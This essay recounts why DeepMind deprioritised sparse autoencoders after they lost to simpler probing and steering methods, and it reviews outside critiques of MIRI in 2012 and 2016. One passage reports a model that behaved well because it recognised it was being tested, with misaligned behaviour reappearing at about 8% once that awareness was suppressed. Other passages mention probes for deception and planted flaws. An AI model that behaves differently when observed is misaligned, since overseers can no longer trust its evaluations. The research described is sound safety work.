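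The score was the chance that a probe would rate a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. A probe using the single best feature of the original SAE couldn't fit even the training data. A sparse probe using about 20 features could, and it scored almost perfectly on new requests of the same kind. On the unfamiliar requests it did distinctly worse than the linear probe, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

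One possible explanation for the gap was that the team had trained its original SAEs on ordinary text rather than conversations. It tried finetuning them on chat data and training new ones from scratch. Both helped about equally, and finetuning closed roughly half the gap. The best single feature now came close to the linear probe in some cases, but the sparse probes still didn't match it.

The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation instead of the activation itself. This lowered the score by less than 0.003 on familiar requests, but on unfamiliar ones it lowered the score by 0.048 with the original SAEs and 0.039 with a finetuned version.

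### Was this a fair test?

Marks thought the results were valuable but that the team had misread them. He argued that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into concepts people could understand, sparse probes might not generalise much better than ordinary ones. In his view, the team had really tested whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on only a few sensible concepts, and he considered the arguments for expecting this somewhat weak. If it doesn't, he thought, that is a limitation of interpretability in general, at least for this sort of task, and not a defect of SAEs.

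Another commenter pointed out that the test started from a human concept, whereas an SAE is supposed to find the model's own concepts. If the model's concept of harm differs slightly from that of the people who labelled the data, an ordinary probe can be trained to match the labels, but a good SAE will capture the model's concept and so score worse. The commenter suggested predicting something about the model instead, such as whether it would refuse a request.

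Smith and colleagues had made similar points in their own post. They said they were, in hindsight, much less sure that even an ideal SAE should perform best. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or their SAEs might have learned the right concepts badly or missed some of them. An SAE might also represent accidents of the data as clearly as real signs of harm, in which case a sparse probe would be no more likely to rely on the real signs. The team guessed that several of these explanations were true.

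One of the researchers replied to Marks that people care about detecting harmful intent, so it counts against SAEs if linear probes can do it and SAEs can't. The researcher would have accepted a slightly worse score from SAEs, but said a large gap suggested that they hadn't found the right concepts, or that harmful intent wasn't one.

Marks's objection is convincing for the sparse probes, but it doesn't apply to the test on reconstructed activations. A perfect SAE would reproduce each activation exactly, so the score wouldn't fall at all, but it fell by 0.039 to 0.048. This loss is small, but it shows that these SAEs left out information the linear probe used, contrary to the claim that nothing was missing.

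Marks said he would accept a different probing test, in which a person reads the feature descriptions and decides which features the probe may use. He expected interpretability to be most valuable where no available data separates the behaviour people want from the behaviour they don't. One of his examples was distinguishing a model that reports what it believes from one that reports what its user believes, which is ARC's problem of the translator and the simulator. The DeepMind experiment had thousands of labelled examples that isolated the concept, so he thought an SAE could add little. Another commenter doubted that such cases would be common in practice if people put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

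### Probes on 113 datasets

Because a single task might suit SAEs badly, Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes on 113 datasets. The tasks included predicting whether a headline had appeared on the front page and whether a tweet expressed happiness. They used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main experiments on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

"Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful? A Case Study in Sparse Probing" tested whether adding SAE probes to five standard kinds of probe improved results. For each dataset, it chose the probe that did best on a held-back portion of the data, first from the standard probes alone and then with SAE probes included, and compared the two choices on separate test data. Choosing probes this way avoids the mistake of trying dozens of SAEs and reporting the one with the best test score, which may beat the baseline partly by luck.

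With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues hadn't expected SAEs to help much there. They had more hope for four harder conditions:

| Condition | How they created it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | As few as 2 training examples | No average improvement |
| Unbalanced classes | Positive examples made up 5% to 95% of the data | No average improvement |
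| Wrong labels | Up to half the training labels flipped at random | SAE probes worse on average than logistic regression |
| Shifted data | 8 datasets with, for example, a change of language or cartoon characters in place of historical figures | SAE probes often worse than logistic regression |

Logistic regression is a standard way to train a linear probe. SAE probes performed best on some datasets, and the practitioner chose them for up to 40 datasets in some conditions, but these choices didn't raise average performance.

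Part of the study resembles the test that Marks said he would accept. For three tasks with shifted data, the researchers took a probe with eight features and asked a language model to rank the features by relevance, given their descriptions and the coming shift. In the task of detecting whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room", the model ranked a feature for mentions of living rooms first and one for scientific equipment last. Keeping only the top feature raised the score by 0.024 on this task and by 0.052 on another. This somewhat supports Marks's idea that readable features are useful when somebody reads them, but the evidence comes from only two tasks.

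### Steering and unlearning

Researchers have also used SAEs for steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs by strengthening or suppressing a feature. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports that Wu and colleagues found steering with SAEs did worse than asking the model for the desired behaviour in a prompt. It also did worse than difference in means, which pushes activations in the direction found by subtracting the average activation on texts that lack some property from the average on texts that have it.

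Gurgurov and colleagues obtained a similar result in 2026, when they steered Llama 3.1 8B to answer in a chosen language. Their combined score for using the right language and giving a relevant answer was 84.5 when they applied difference in means directly to the activations and 42.3 when they applied it to SAE features. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the two versions acted on different layers of the model, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap.

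Kantamneni and colleagues cite a negative result on unlearning, the removal of dangerous knowledge from a model. Farrell and colleagues found that holding features related to biological weapons at a fixed value was less effective than existing unlearning methods.

Edits with SAEs can go wrong partly because the reconstruction is imperfect. In the invented example, the SAE detects only a threat of strength 3.2 in the activation (0, −4). Deleting the threat and passing the new reconstruction to the model changes the activation to (0, 0), which removes the French too. A more careful edit subtracts only the threat feature from the original activation, giving (1.92, −1.44). This preserves some of the French, but the correct result is (3, 0).

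An edit that works may also be misleading. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which changing a model's activations along one direction changed its answer through a route the model hadn't been using. Such an edit gives people some control over the model but doesn't show how the model reached its original answer.

### Features in random networks

If SAEs reveal what a model has learned, they should find much less in a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia, a family of public models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of similar size, trained SAEs on the randomized models and had a language model describe 100 features from each SAE.

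In many settings, the descriptions predicted the features' behaviour about as well for random models as for trained ones. The scores fell nearly to chance only in a control where a word's starting activation was a new random vector each time the word appeared. Training made more difference in the smallest models, and earlier researchers had found a clear difference in single-layer models.

This result is less damaging than it may sound. A random network still preserves information about the words in its input, so an SAE that finds a feature for one particular word has found something real. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different words activated each feature. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as expected if they represent abstract concepts, while those in random models responded to only one word or a few. The SAEs therefore captured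 a difference between trained and random models that the standard score didn't reflect.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes a similar experiment from February 2026 that randomised parts of the SAE but not the model. In one version, the feature directions were random and fixed. In another, they could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. A third version had a random encoder. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, where a higher score is better.

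| SAE | Reconstruction | Probe with 1 feature | Probe with 5 features | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions close to random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The last column measures whether swapping features can, for example, change the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan without changing its answer that Parisians speak French. The researchers concluded that their random baselines match trained SAEs. One baseline does on this measure, and its features were nearly as easy to describe, scoring 0.88 against 0.90. But no baseline matches the trained SAE in every column, and the trained SAE is clearly ahead with five features. In the paper's 30 comparisons across models and layers, the trained SAE had a statistically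 significant lead in all 30 for reconstruction, 21 for one-feature probes and 20 for editing.

The second version is also less random than it appears. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction has a similarity of almost 0 with any given concept, but a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still learn to reach about 0.6 with a concept. When the researchers raised the minimum to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.3 with a concept, the editing score fell only to 0.68. They were right that good scores on these tests don't prove an SAE has found a model's true features. They also wrote that they were criticizing the tests, not rejecting SAEs.

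### Dictionaries with known answers

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers have built artificial data whose features they know. In the February 2026 experiment, each activation consisted of 100 numbers and combined about 20 features from a list of 3,200. The SAEs were given the correct number of features and level of sparsity, an advantage they wouldn't have on a real model.

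When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, TopK SAEs recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7–9%. All four designs still explained 71% of the variance in the activations. They had found mainly the most common features. Rare features contribute so little to the average reconstruction error that training does little to make an SAE learn them, but a safety researcher may be looking for a rare concept such as deception.

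When all the features were equally common, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them, but the BatchTopK SAE found only 3 out of 3,200. The failure is therefore avoidable but hard to predict. TopK did not have this advantage on real activations. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe another 2026 experiment, by Chen and colleagues, that tested a newer method on 128 known features. The method recovered all of them when its assumptions about how common they were covered the true range, but only 3.9% when those assumptions were wrong.

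*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger artificial test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features can occur only together with a more general one, just as a golden retriever is always a dog. None of the SAEs tested learned the features perfectly, and probes based on SAEs again did poorly. Every feature in the artificial data was a direction by design, so these results can't be explained by one defence of SAEs, which is that they would inevitably struggle if real models don't store concepts as directions.

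The results still depend heavily on how the SAEs are trained and tested. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared five types and found that Matryoshka SAEs learned the best features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that Matryoshka SAEs came last out of four on the same benchmark, with different training settings and a different measure of success.

When the true features are known, researchers can also check the benchmarks themselves. Chanin ran some benchmarks from the standard SAE collection on a perfect SAE, built directly from the true features. One benchmark, based on Marks's SHIFT technique, ranked it below 11 of 35 ordinary trained SAEs. On real models, this benchmark and a related one sometimes gave an SAE lower scores the longer it trained, so developers who relied on them could have rejected real improvements. The benchmark based on the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues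 was the most reliable, which slightly strengthens their negative result, but it was also poor at distinguishing SAEs of similar quality.

### Where SAEs helped

SAEs were most clearly successful when researchers didn't know in advance what they were looking for. While preparing their experiment, Smith and colleagues checked which SAE features best separated harmful requests from harmless ones. One of the best features responded to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a probe could have done well by detecting them. The team removed this and other accidental differences before comparing the probes. Linear probes won, partly because SAEs had helped the team clean the data.

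The team wasn't sure it would have noticed the problem without an SAE. But Kantamneni and colleagues used a linear probe to find similar faults in datasets. They ran the probe over a large body of ordinary text and read the passages that activated it most. SAEs still have a practical advantage. Because they reveal something about the data and not only about one model, a researcher can inspect a dataset with a small public model and its existing SAEs before training a probe on a much larger model.

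Other apparent successes of SAEs also looked weaker when compared with alternative methods. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found that SAE probes had a slight advantage in detecting misuse of biology when they could use each feature's strongest activation anywhere in a prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues showed that this approach doesn't consistently beat ordinary probes that learn which parts of a prompt to attend to. SAEs also seemed useful in an auditing game, in which investigators look for a flaw that other researchers have planted in a model. Marks, who helped run the game, later acknowledged that searching the model's training data by meaning was a good alternative.

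Karvonen and colleagues reported one of the few SAE improvements over baselines that have held up. They used SAE features to stop a model from writing regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text, and this worked better than other methods when labelled examples were scarce. Smith and colleagues thought this and similar successes were somewhat niche or contrived, since a regular expression is an unusually simple concept for an SAE to capture.

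The favourable work of 2026 is also task-specific. Kim and colleagues used an SAE to find the parts of a text's numerical summary that reflect its language, then removed them so that a search could match documents by meaning across languages. The SAE only has to separate language from meaning well enough to improve the search, so this can work even if its features aren't the ones the model uses.

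Generating hypotheses also requires little of SAEs. A researcher with a large collection of labelled texts can use SAE features to suggest what distinguishes one group from another, then check each suggestion separately. A linear probe is less suitable here because someone has to decide what it should detect before training it. The more natural alternatives are other ways of finding patterns without labels, such as clustering, or asking a language model to read the texts. In the discussion with Marks, one participant thought it was still unclear whether SAEs were better than these alternatives, some of which avoid the large initial cost of training an SAE.

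## Who and what persuaded researchers to step back from sparse autoencoders?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had good reason to want sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to succeed. Five of the eight people who signed its March 2025 announcement had helped design the JumpReLU SAE. The team had also published Gemma Scope, a large collection of trained SAEs that researchers elsewhere used in their experiments. Rohin Shah, the early critic of impact measures, also signed the announcement.

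Smith and colleagues wrote that their disappointing probe results alone would not have made them change direction, and that other people's results had helped persuade them. Neither Turner nor ARC said anything as direct about their critics. But some of the people whose results helped persuade Smith and colleagues were members of their own team or researchers the team was mentoring.

### The team's reasons

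The team thought no single failure meant much, because nobody yet knew which tasks suited SAEs. It was more worried that people had rarely found a practical task on which SAEs clearly beat simpler methods. It reasoned that if SAEs were a major advance, such tasks shouldn't have been so hard to find. This argument needs results from many kinds of task, more than one team could easily gather, so the team's case relied heavily on other people's experiments.

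Smith and colleagues cited three studies with negative results, on probing, unlearning and steering. They also mentioned that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, had found linear probes better than SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

Neel Nanda, who leads the team, gave his reasons in a reply to Marks. SAEs had failed on several practical tasks and had known defects, such as missing features and features that absorb one another. Their few successes seemed contrived or consisted only of discovering things. Nanda found it awkward to announce a conclusion based on all this alongside a single experiment, because readers assumed the experiment explained the decision.

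Not all of his colleagues weighed the evidence as he did. One participant in the discussion, who had worked on the early experiments, had lost confidence in interpretability more broadly and mostly moved on to evaluations and other uses of a model's internals.

The team was also pessimistic about close relatives of SAEs, such as transcoders, which learn to imitate what part of a network computes instead of rebuilding its activations. It still thought SAE research was worth doing, provided that researchers stopped competing over small gains in reconstruction and studied why SAEs failed on practical tasks. It admitted that it could not easily tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one, so it had deprioritised SAEs without abandoning them.

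### How external was the parallel work?

The three studies came out before the announcement, in October 2024, January 2025 and February 2025. All three included SAEs from Gemma Scope, so the results were directly relevant to the team's own work.

In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), Farrell, Lau and Conmy tried to remove dangerous biological knowledge from two small models. Farrell and Lau did the work in the MATS mentoring programme. Arthur Conmy was on the DeepMind team and signed its announcement five months later.

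Their result was more mixed than its citation in a list of failures suggests. Suppressing a single feature could remove some of the knowledge with little other damage. When they suppressed several features at once, the model did worse on unrelated questions than after an existing unlearning method, although its predictions of ordinary text suffered less. They concluded that either SAEs or the way they were used would have to change a great deal. So Conmy knew about the problem in October 2024, when he joined in proposing ways to fix it. The unlearning result may have contributed to the later decision, but it evidently wasn't enough by itself.

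Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, were the most independent. Seven of the eight authors worked at Stanford University and the eighth at another research group, though they thanked Nanda for advice on choosing SAE features, and Open Philanthropy paid for part of the work. Nanda's advice makes the result more persuasive, because he had every reason to want a fair test of SAEs and a chance to improve it. However, *AxBench* also introduced the authors' own steering method, which did much better than SAEs.

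Wu and colleagues compared methods of steering models to work 500 concepts into their answers, and scored the results from 0 to 2. SAEs averaged 0.165, against 0.239 for difference in means and 0.894 for asking in the prompt. Linear probes, which had beaten SAEs at detecting harmful requests, did even worse at steering, averaging 0.098.

Kantamneni and colleagues were somewhere between these two groups. They had close ties to the DeepMind team, but both lead authors worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They also didn't oppose SAEs, since an earlier round of their own experiments had looked more promising.

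| Study | Subject | Authors who signed the March announcement | Other ties to the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farrell and colleagues | Unlearning | 1 of 3 | Two authors worked in MATS |
| Wu and colleagues | Steering and detection | 0 of 8 | Advice from Nanda |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Probing | 2 of 5 | Nanda supervised the project in MATS |

The team referred readers to a survey, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey et al., 2025), for problems with SAEs beyond those it described itself. The survey's many authors included Conmy and Nanda from the team, as well as Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the study of 113 datasets, and Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote *AxBench*.

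People also moved between the groups. Joshua Engels, a lead author of the study of 113 datasets, co-wrote the DeepMind team's December 2025 account of its strategy. So did Bilal Chughtai, whom Farrell and Lau had thanked for help with their early experiments.

A small community, with DeepMind's team near its centre, tested SAEs in several places at once, and the team then decided what the results meant for its own work. People who didn't work at DeepMind led all three studies, so counting only the Stanford study and Apollo's work as outside critique would understate the outside contribution. But members of the team took part in two of the three and could have known the results long before publication. The publication dates therefore can't show when the evidence began to change anyone's mind.

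### The demand for a practical test

SAEs had been improving steadily by the usual measures, such as how accurately they rebuilt a model's activations. They looked bad only because researchers had begun comparing them with simpler methods on practical tasks. Whoever persuaded the field to change its measure of success therefore had more influence than any one negative result.

Marks partly credited Nanda with persuading interpretability researchers to pay attention to practical applications. Nanda's team in turn credited other people. In its December 2025 retrospective, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team said it had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and had made serious mistakes in how it measured progress. In the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, the 2023 Anthropic paper that helped make SAEs popular, the team had learned little about whether SAEs could make a model's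 activations readable. It doubted that it could have confidently reached its later conclusion without practical tests.

The team thanked nine people for making its main points earlier and influencing its thinking, including Christopher Potts of Stanford, a co-author of *AxBench*, and Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT. Elsewhere in the retrospective, it named Casper, Buck Shlegeris and Jacob Steinhardt as people outside the big AI companies who had argued for a similar approach. It was especially grateful to Shah for many long discussions and for having been right about much of this well before the rest of the team.

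These acknowledgments are good evidence that criticism had an effect, since researchers have little to gain from admitting that others saw the problem first. They cover a whole approach to research, not just the decision about SAEs, so they don't show which conversation mattered in March. But they suggest that the most influential criticism was a general demand for practical tests, which the team heard from other institutions and from a colleague who signed the announcement.

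### Critics who rejected the whole approach

In 2023 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie made a more general argument against interpretability in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, published on LessWrong. He doubted that studying a model's internals would reveal deception, thought simpler precautions were more promising, and worried that the field was attracting too many new researchers.

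Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had been sceptical for longer. He and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that neural networks, like other complex systems, may not reduce to mechanisms people can follow. The article appeared in May, too late to influence the decision in March. But in the comments under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Hendrycks pointed to older criticisms and said his doubts had led him to leave interpretability out of his earlier list of unsolved problems in AI safety. He called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and blamed a culture of "genius worship" for the approach's long dominance.

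In March, the team explained its decision by citing experiments and technical defects, not arguments of this kind. The nine people it had thanked in December did not include Segerie or Hendrycks, though the team added that there were probably many others.

Their reasons only partly overlap with the team's. Segerie's worry that the field had too many researchers resembles the team's guess that it had over-invested in SAEs. But the team reached that view because SAEs repeatedly did worse than simpler methods, whereas Segerie had doubted that interpretability tools would do much for safety even if they improved.

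By December the team's view of neural networks had come closer to Hendrycks and Hiscott's. It suspected that a network has some clear structure that researchers can find, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that they had made little progress in understanding. However, the team said its change of direction did not depend on this view.

The critics may still deserve credit for being right. Hendrycks expected little from the approach years before the experiments, and the DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on work it later regretted. But most ambitious research programmes disappoint, so a general prediction of failure is weak evidence that a critic understood the problem. The experiments were more informative because they contradicted a specific prediction about how well readable features would generalise.

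### Who kept using dictionary methods?

Anthropic did not step back, and at about the time of DeepMind's announcement it published research using cross-layer transcoders. These learn a dictionary of features, as SAEs do, but each feature can help reproduce what several later layers compute, so researchers can trace how one feature leads to another. Anthropic's researchers used the transcoders to find signs that a model plans ahead.

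In the discussion with Marks, one participant who shared many of the DeepMind team's doubts about SAEs liked this work, and thought that Anthropic's researchers no longer claimed to have found the model's true features and were willing to adjust the results by hand. Anthropic's aims may also explain why the negative results affected it less. A linear probe can detect harmful intent, but it doesn't trace the steps by which a model reaches an answer, so probes outperforming SAEs would matter less to someone who wants to study those steps.

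Anthropic's researchers also used simpler tools when those worked. When they tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, its rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, because it often recognised that it was being tested and behaved well. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with this recognition, and the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, not from an SAE. DeepMind's researchers said that in 2024 they would have expected SAEs to help with this kind of task. Nanda (2025) used the example again that December in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The experiment came too late to have caused the decision in March, but it strengthened the DeepMind team's belief that it had chosen correctly.

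Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, argued that earlier studies might have underestimated how useful SAEs are in practice, because they had mostly used clean, well-labelled data that changed little between training and testing. It made this argument in a report on using SAE probes to find personal information for the Japanese company Rakuten. The worry is reasonable in general, but it doesn't fit the two main studies well. Kantamneni and colleagues deliberately corrupted labels and shifted their data, and DeepMind's main test used unfamiliar kinds of request. DeepMind's researchers did acknowledge a study by Nguyen and colleagues in which SAEs seemed better at recognising personal information, but noted that the result reversed when all the text was in English.

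A more direct challenge came in May 2026 with *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), from the Technical University of Denmark. Wu and colleagues had suspected that poor descriptions of SAE features accounted for some of the bad results. When they chose each feature using labelled examples instead of its description, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, close to the 0.940 of a linear probe, but steering didn't improve. Jørgensen and Hansen developed a better way of choosing and describing features with labelled data, and their SAEs steered almost as well as LoRA, a common method of finetuning a model by training a small number of extra weights.

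If this holds up, some of the evidence that persuaded DeepMind reflected how researchers chose features rather than what SAEs had learned. But it doesn't restore the original hope for SAEs. LoRA averaged 0.615 on the Stanford benchmark, still well below prompting, and a method that needs labelled examples loses some of the advantage of finding concepts without them.

Unlearning has a similar history. In the same month as DeepMind's announcement, *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) defended an approach close to the one that had disappointed Farrell and his co-authors. Researchers were still publishing SAE methods for unlearning in September 2026, including *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) and *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026). Academic interest in SAEs continued after DeepMind's decision, and the team had never said it should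 end.

### What DeepMind gave up

DeepMind didn't stop producing SAEs either. On 22 December 2025, three weeks after the retrospective, it announced Gemma Scope 2, a new edition of its public collection. This fits the team's position that SAEs are a powerful way of discovering things nobody had thought to look for. In one project supervised by team members, researchers using SAEs to study false answers came across features that became active when a prompt mentioned a person or thing the model could give facts about. Strengthening those features could make the model give invented facts about unfamiliar people and things. The team was also still enthusiastic about using SAEs to look for evidence that a model is scheming.

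The team did abandon its larger goal of reverse-engineering neural networks completely, for which SAEs were supposed to supply the readable parts. Robert Wiblin interviewed Nanda in July 2025 and summarised him as thinking this ambition was "probably dead". Nanda saw no way to reach a deep and reliable understanding of AI systems before competition pushed companies to deploy very powerful ones. In December the team agreed that, strictly speaking, it was giving up on complete reverse-engineering, though it didn't want everyone else to stop.

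Its new approach is to choose a problem that matters for safety, find a task that measures progress on it, and try the simplest methods first. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives reasons for this that go well beyond SAEs. Newer models showed behaviour worth studying, such as deception and awareness of being tested, while most existing interpretability methods struggled with long chains of reasoning and models that act as agents. The team denied that it had changed direction to prove itself useful to Google.

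Critics of this wider change made the opposite complaint to Hendrycks's. In the comments, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity and that researchers can seldom say in advance how they will be useful. He feared that a generation of safety researchers had stopped even trying to solve the central problem. Members of the team disagreed with each other about how much curiosity-driven work to do, but accepted that some of the field should keep doing it. Within days, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argued for the goal that DeepMind had given up, and *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* later criticised judging such research by its results on chosen tasks.

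Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 full-time-equivalent researchers now work in this style. It lists Nanda and Marks among them, although they disagreed that spring about how to interpret the evidence on SAEs.

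## Did outside reviews of whole organisations change their research?

The people who tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were judging one method. Other critics have reviewed whole organisations, including their management, communication and choice of research. An organisation might fix its accounts and write more clearly without changing its research.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has had two outside reviews of the whole organisation. It began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and aimed to develop a "Friendliness theory", an account of how to give a superhuman AI goals that are good for people.

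### The critique of 2012

In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, posted *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* on LessWrong to explain why GiveWell didn't recommend donating to the institute.

Karnofsky first asked readers to suppose that the institute had built a superhuman AI, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked a formal argument that its goals were friendly. He still put the chance of disaster above 90%. He quoted Wei Dai, who had pointed out that even after decades of practice, cryptographers still find mistakes in security proofs or in the definitions of security behind them. The machine could also have the right goals but a mistaken picture of the world. Karnofsky thought complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way, and this one allowed no trial run.

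Karnofsky's second objection was that the institute ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. Both begin by calculating which action would do best on some measure, given the data they have. An agent then carries out the action, whereas a tool shows people the result and leaves the decision to them. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, but it doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky believed that advanced AI could work the same way, and that people could use such a tool to study how to build a safe agent. He found almost nothing from the institute explaining why advanced AI would have to be an agent.

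He also thought that the institute's picture of the future was too specific, and that other technology might change the world so much before superhuman AI arrived that any theory from 2012 would be useless. He put the chance at over 90% that the institute's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant or meaningless, and compared some of its work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use.

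Karnofsky also had a low opinion of the institute's management. Its staff published little, set few measurable goals, and spent much of their time on things other than AI theory, such as teaching people to reason better. In 2009 somebody had stolen $118,803 from the institute, 22% of that year's budget.

### What the institute changed

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft and largely agreed. He said the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or incorrect but never clearly answered in the institute's writing. In the comments under the post, he described improvements already under way. The institute had hired him and a new director of development in September 2011, eight months before the critique. Several people now checked its bank accounts regularly. When Muehlhauser took over and telephoned the institute's advisers, most told him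 that nobody there had ever asked for their advice.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, added that he had never been able to run the organisation and had known it, and that the institute had survived until it found somebody who could.

The post therefore can't have started the changes in management, and Karnofsky acknowledged the new leadership's efforts. But he had raised several of the same complaints in an interview with the institute in 2011, the year it hired the two men, so his influence may have begun then.

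Karnofsky's argument about tools met more resistance. One early commenter argued that the hard part is getting the mathematics right, and that calling a system a tool doesn't make this much easier. A systems administrator described how tools turn into agents in ordinary work. Someone writes a program that answers a question, finds that its answers are reliable, and then lets it act on them to save time. Another commenter pointed out that people who follow a complicated plan without understanding it may be doing whatever the machine would have done. These last two commenters accepted Karnofsky's distinction but questioned how much safety it would provide once people relied on the tool.

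In 2013 the institute changed its name to MIRI and made technical research its main activity. This fits Karnofsky's complaint that the staff spent too little time on theory. That October he discussed strategy with the institute's leaders, who told him about mathematical work from a workshop the previous November, according to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). The workshop was only six months after his post.

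Karnofsky's post may have helped to push MIRI into research, but the research didn't move towards his view. MIRI's new agenda, "agent foundations", was highly theoretical and concerned how an ideal agent should reason and make decisions. Karnofsky had already argued that theory of this kind would probably be irrelevant and that relying on it would be dangerous.

Over the next few years, Karnofsky's own organisation changed at least as much. Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell, made risks from advanced AI one of its main subjects and has said that its conversations with MIRI were part of the reason. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that for some time he had thought he and most of MIRI's supporters disagreed mainly about whether a tiny chance of success could justify a donation. He had already noted in 2012 that MIRI's leaders rejected the argument that it could.

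### The reviews of 2016

When Open Philanthropy considered a grant to MIRI in 2016, its staff found the research hard to judge and organised a much more thorough review. MIRI chose five results from the previous 18 months. Open Philanthropy recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers, and also consulted four technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Staff member Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. He, his colleagues and the advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

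Four of the five results concerned logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about things that follow from what one already knows. For example, nobody has worked out the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π. Standard probability theory assigns a probability of either 0 or 1 to its being a 7, because the definition of π determines the digit, but a sensible person would say about 1/10. MIRI wanted a theory that would assign such probabilities to any mathematical claim, including claims about what a computer program will output.

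The fifth result concerned a program that installs a new version of itself only after checking a proof that the new version is safe. Gödel's theorems prevent a powerful logical system from proving its own consistency, so the program can't simply trust all proofs in the logic it uses. Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar wrote prototype software that automatically proves principles for trusting such proofs. The number of successive versions these principles cover depends on how strong an assumption about infinite sets the user accepts. Fallenstein and Kumar had not yet applied the principles to a program that updates itself.

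The table covers the three papers in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016).

| Paper | What it contributes | Outside reviewers | Open Philanthropy's advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | Software that reasons about proofs in almost its own logic | One, who guessed that about 20 people in the world were ready to start such a project | One thought it about as promising as other safety research, the other less promising than usual |
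| *Inductive Coherence* | Probabilities for mathematical claims that respect the logical relations between them | Two, neither of them much impressed | One, who doubted that it would help with real systems |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | A way to learn patterns in computations whose results arrive later and later | One thought an expert could reproduce it in weeks, the other that a good graduate student would need a day or two | One, who thought results of this sort weren't very difficult |

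The method in *Inductive Coherence* produces a series of estimates that eventually settle, but the time needed for the nth estimate grows double-exponentially. If it took exactly 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps, the fifth estimate would need about 4 billion steps and the sixth about 18 billion billion. One outside reviewer objected that anyone who stopped early would not know how close the estimate was to its final value. An adviser added that a system could meet the paper's standard and still be certain of something false at any particular moment, as long as it would correct itself given more time. For safety, the adviser wanted to know whether a system with limited time was behaving reasonably, and preferred work like double Q-learning, which corrects a common learning algorithm's tendency to overestimate how well things will go.

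Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress. It also tentatively concluded that MIRI's agenda had little potential compared with other research it might support. Its staff described the five results as roughly what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Christiano, who had thought about these problems the longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

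### MIRI's answer

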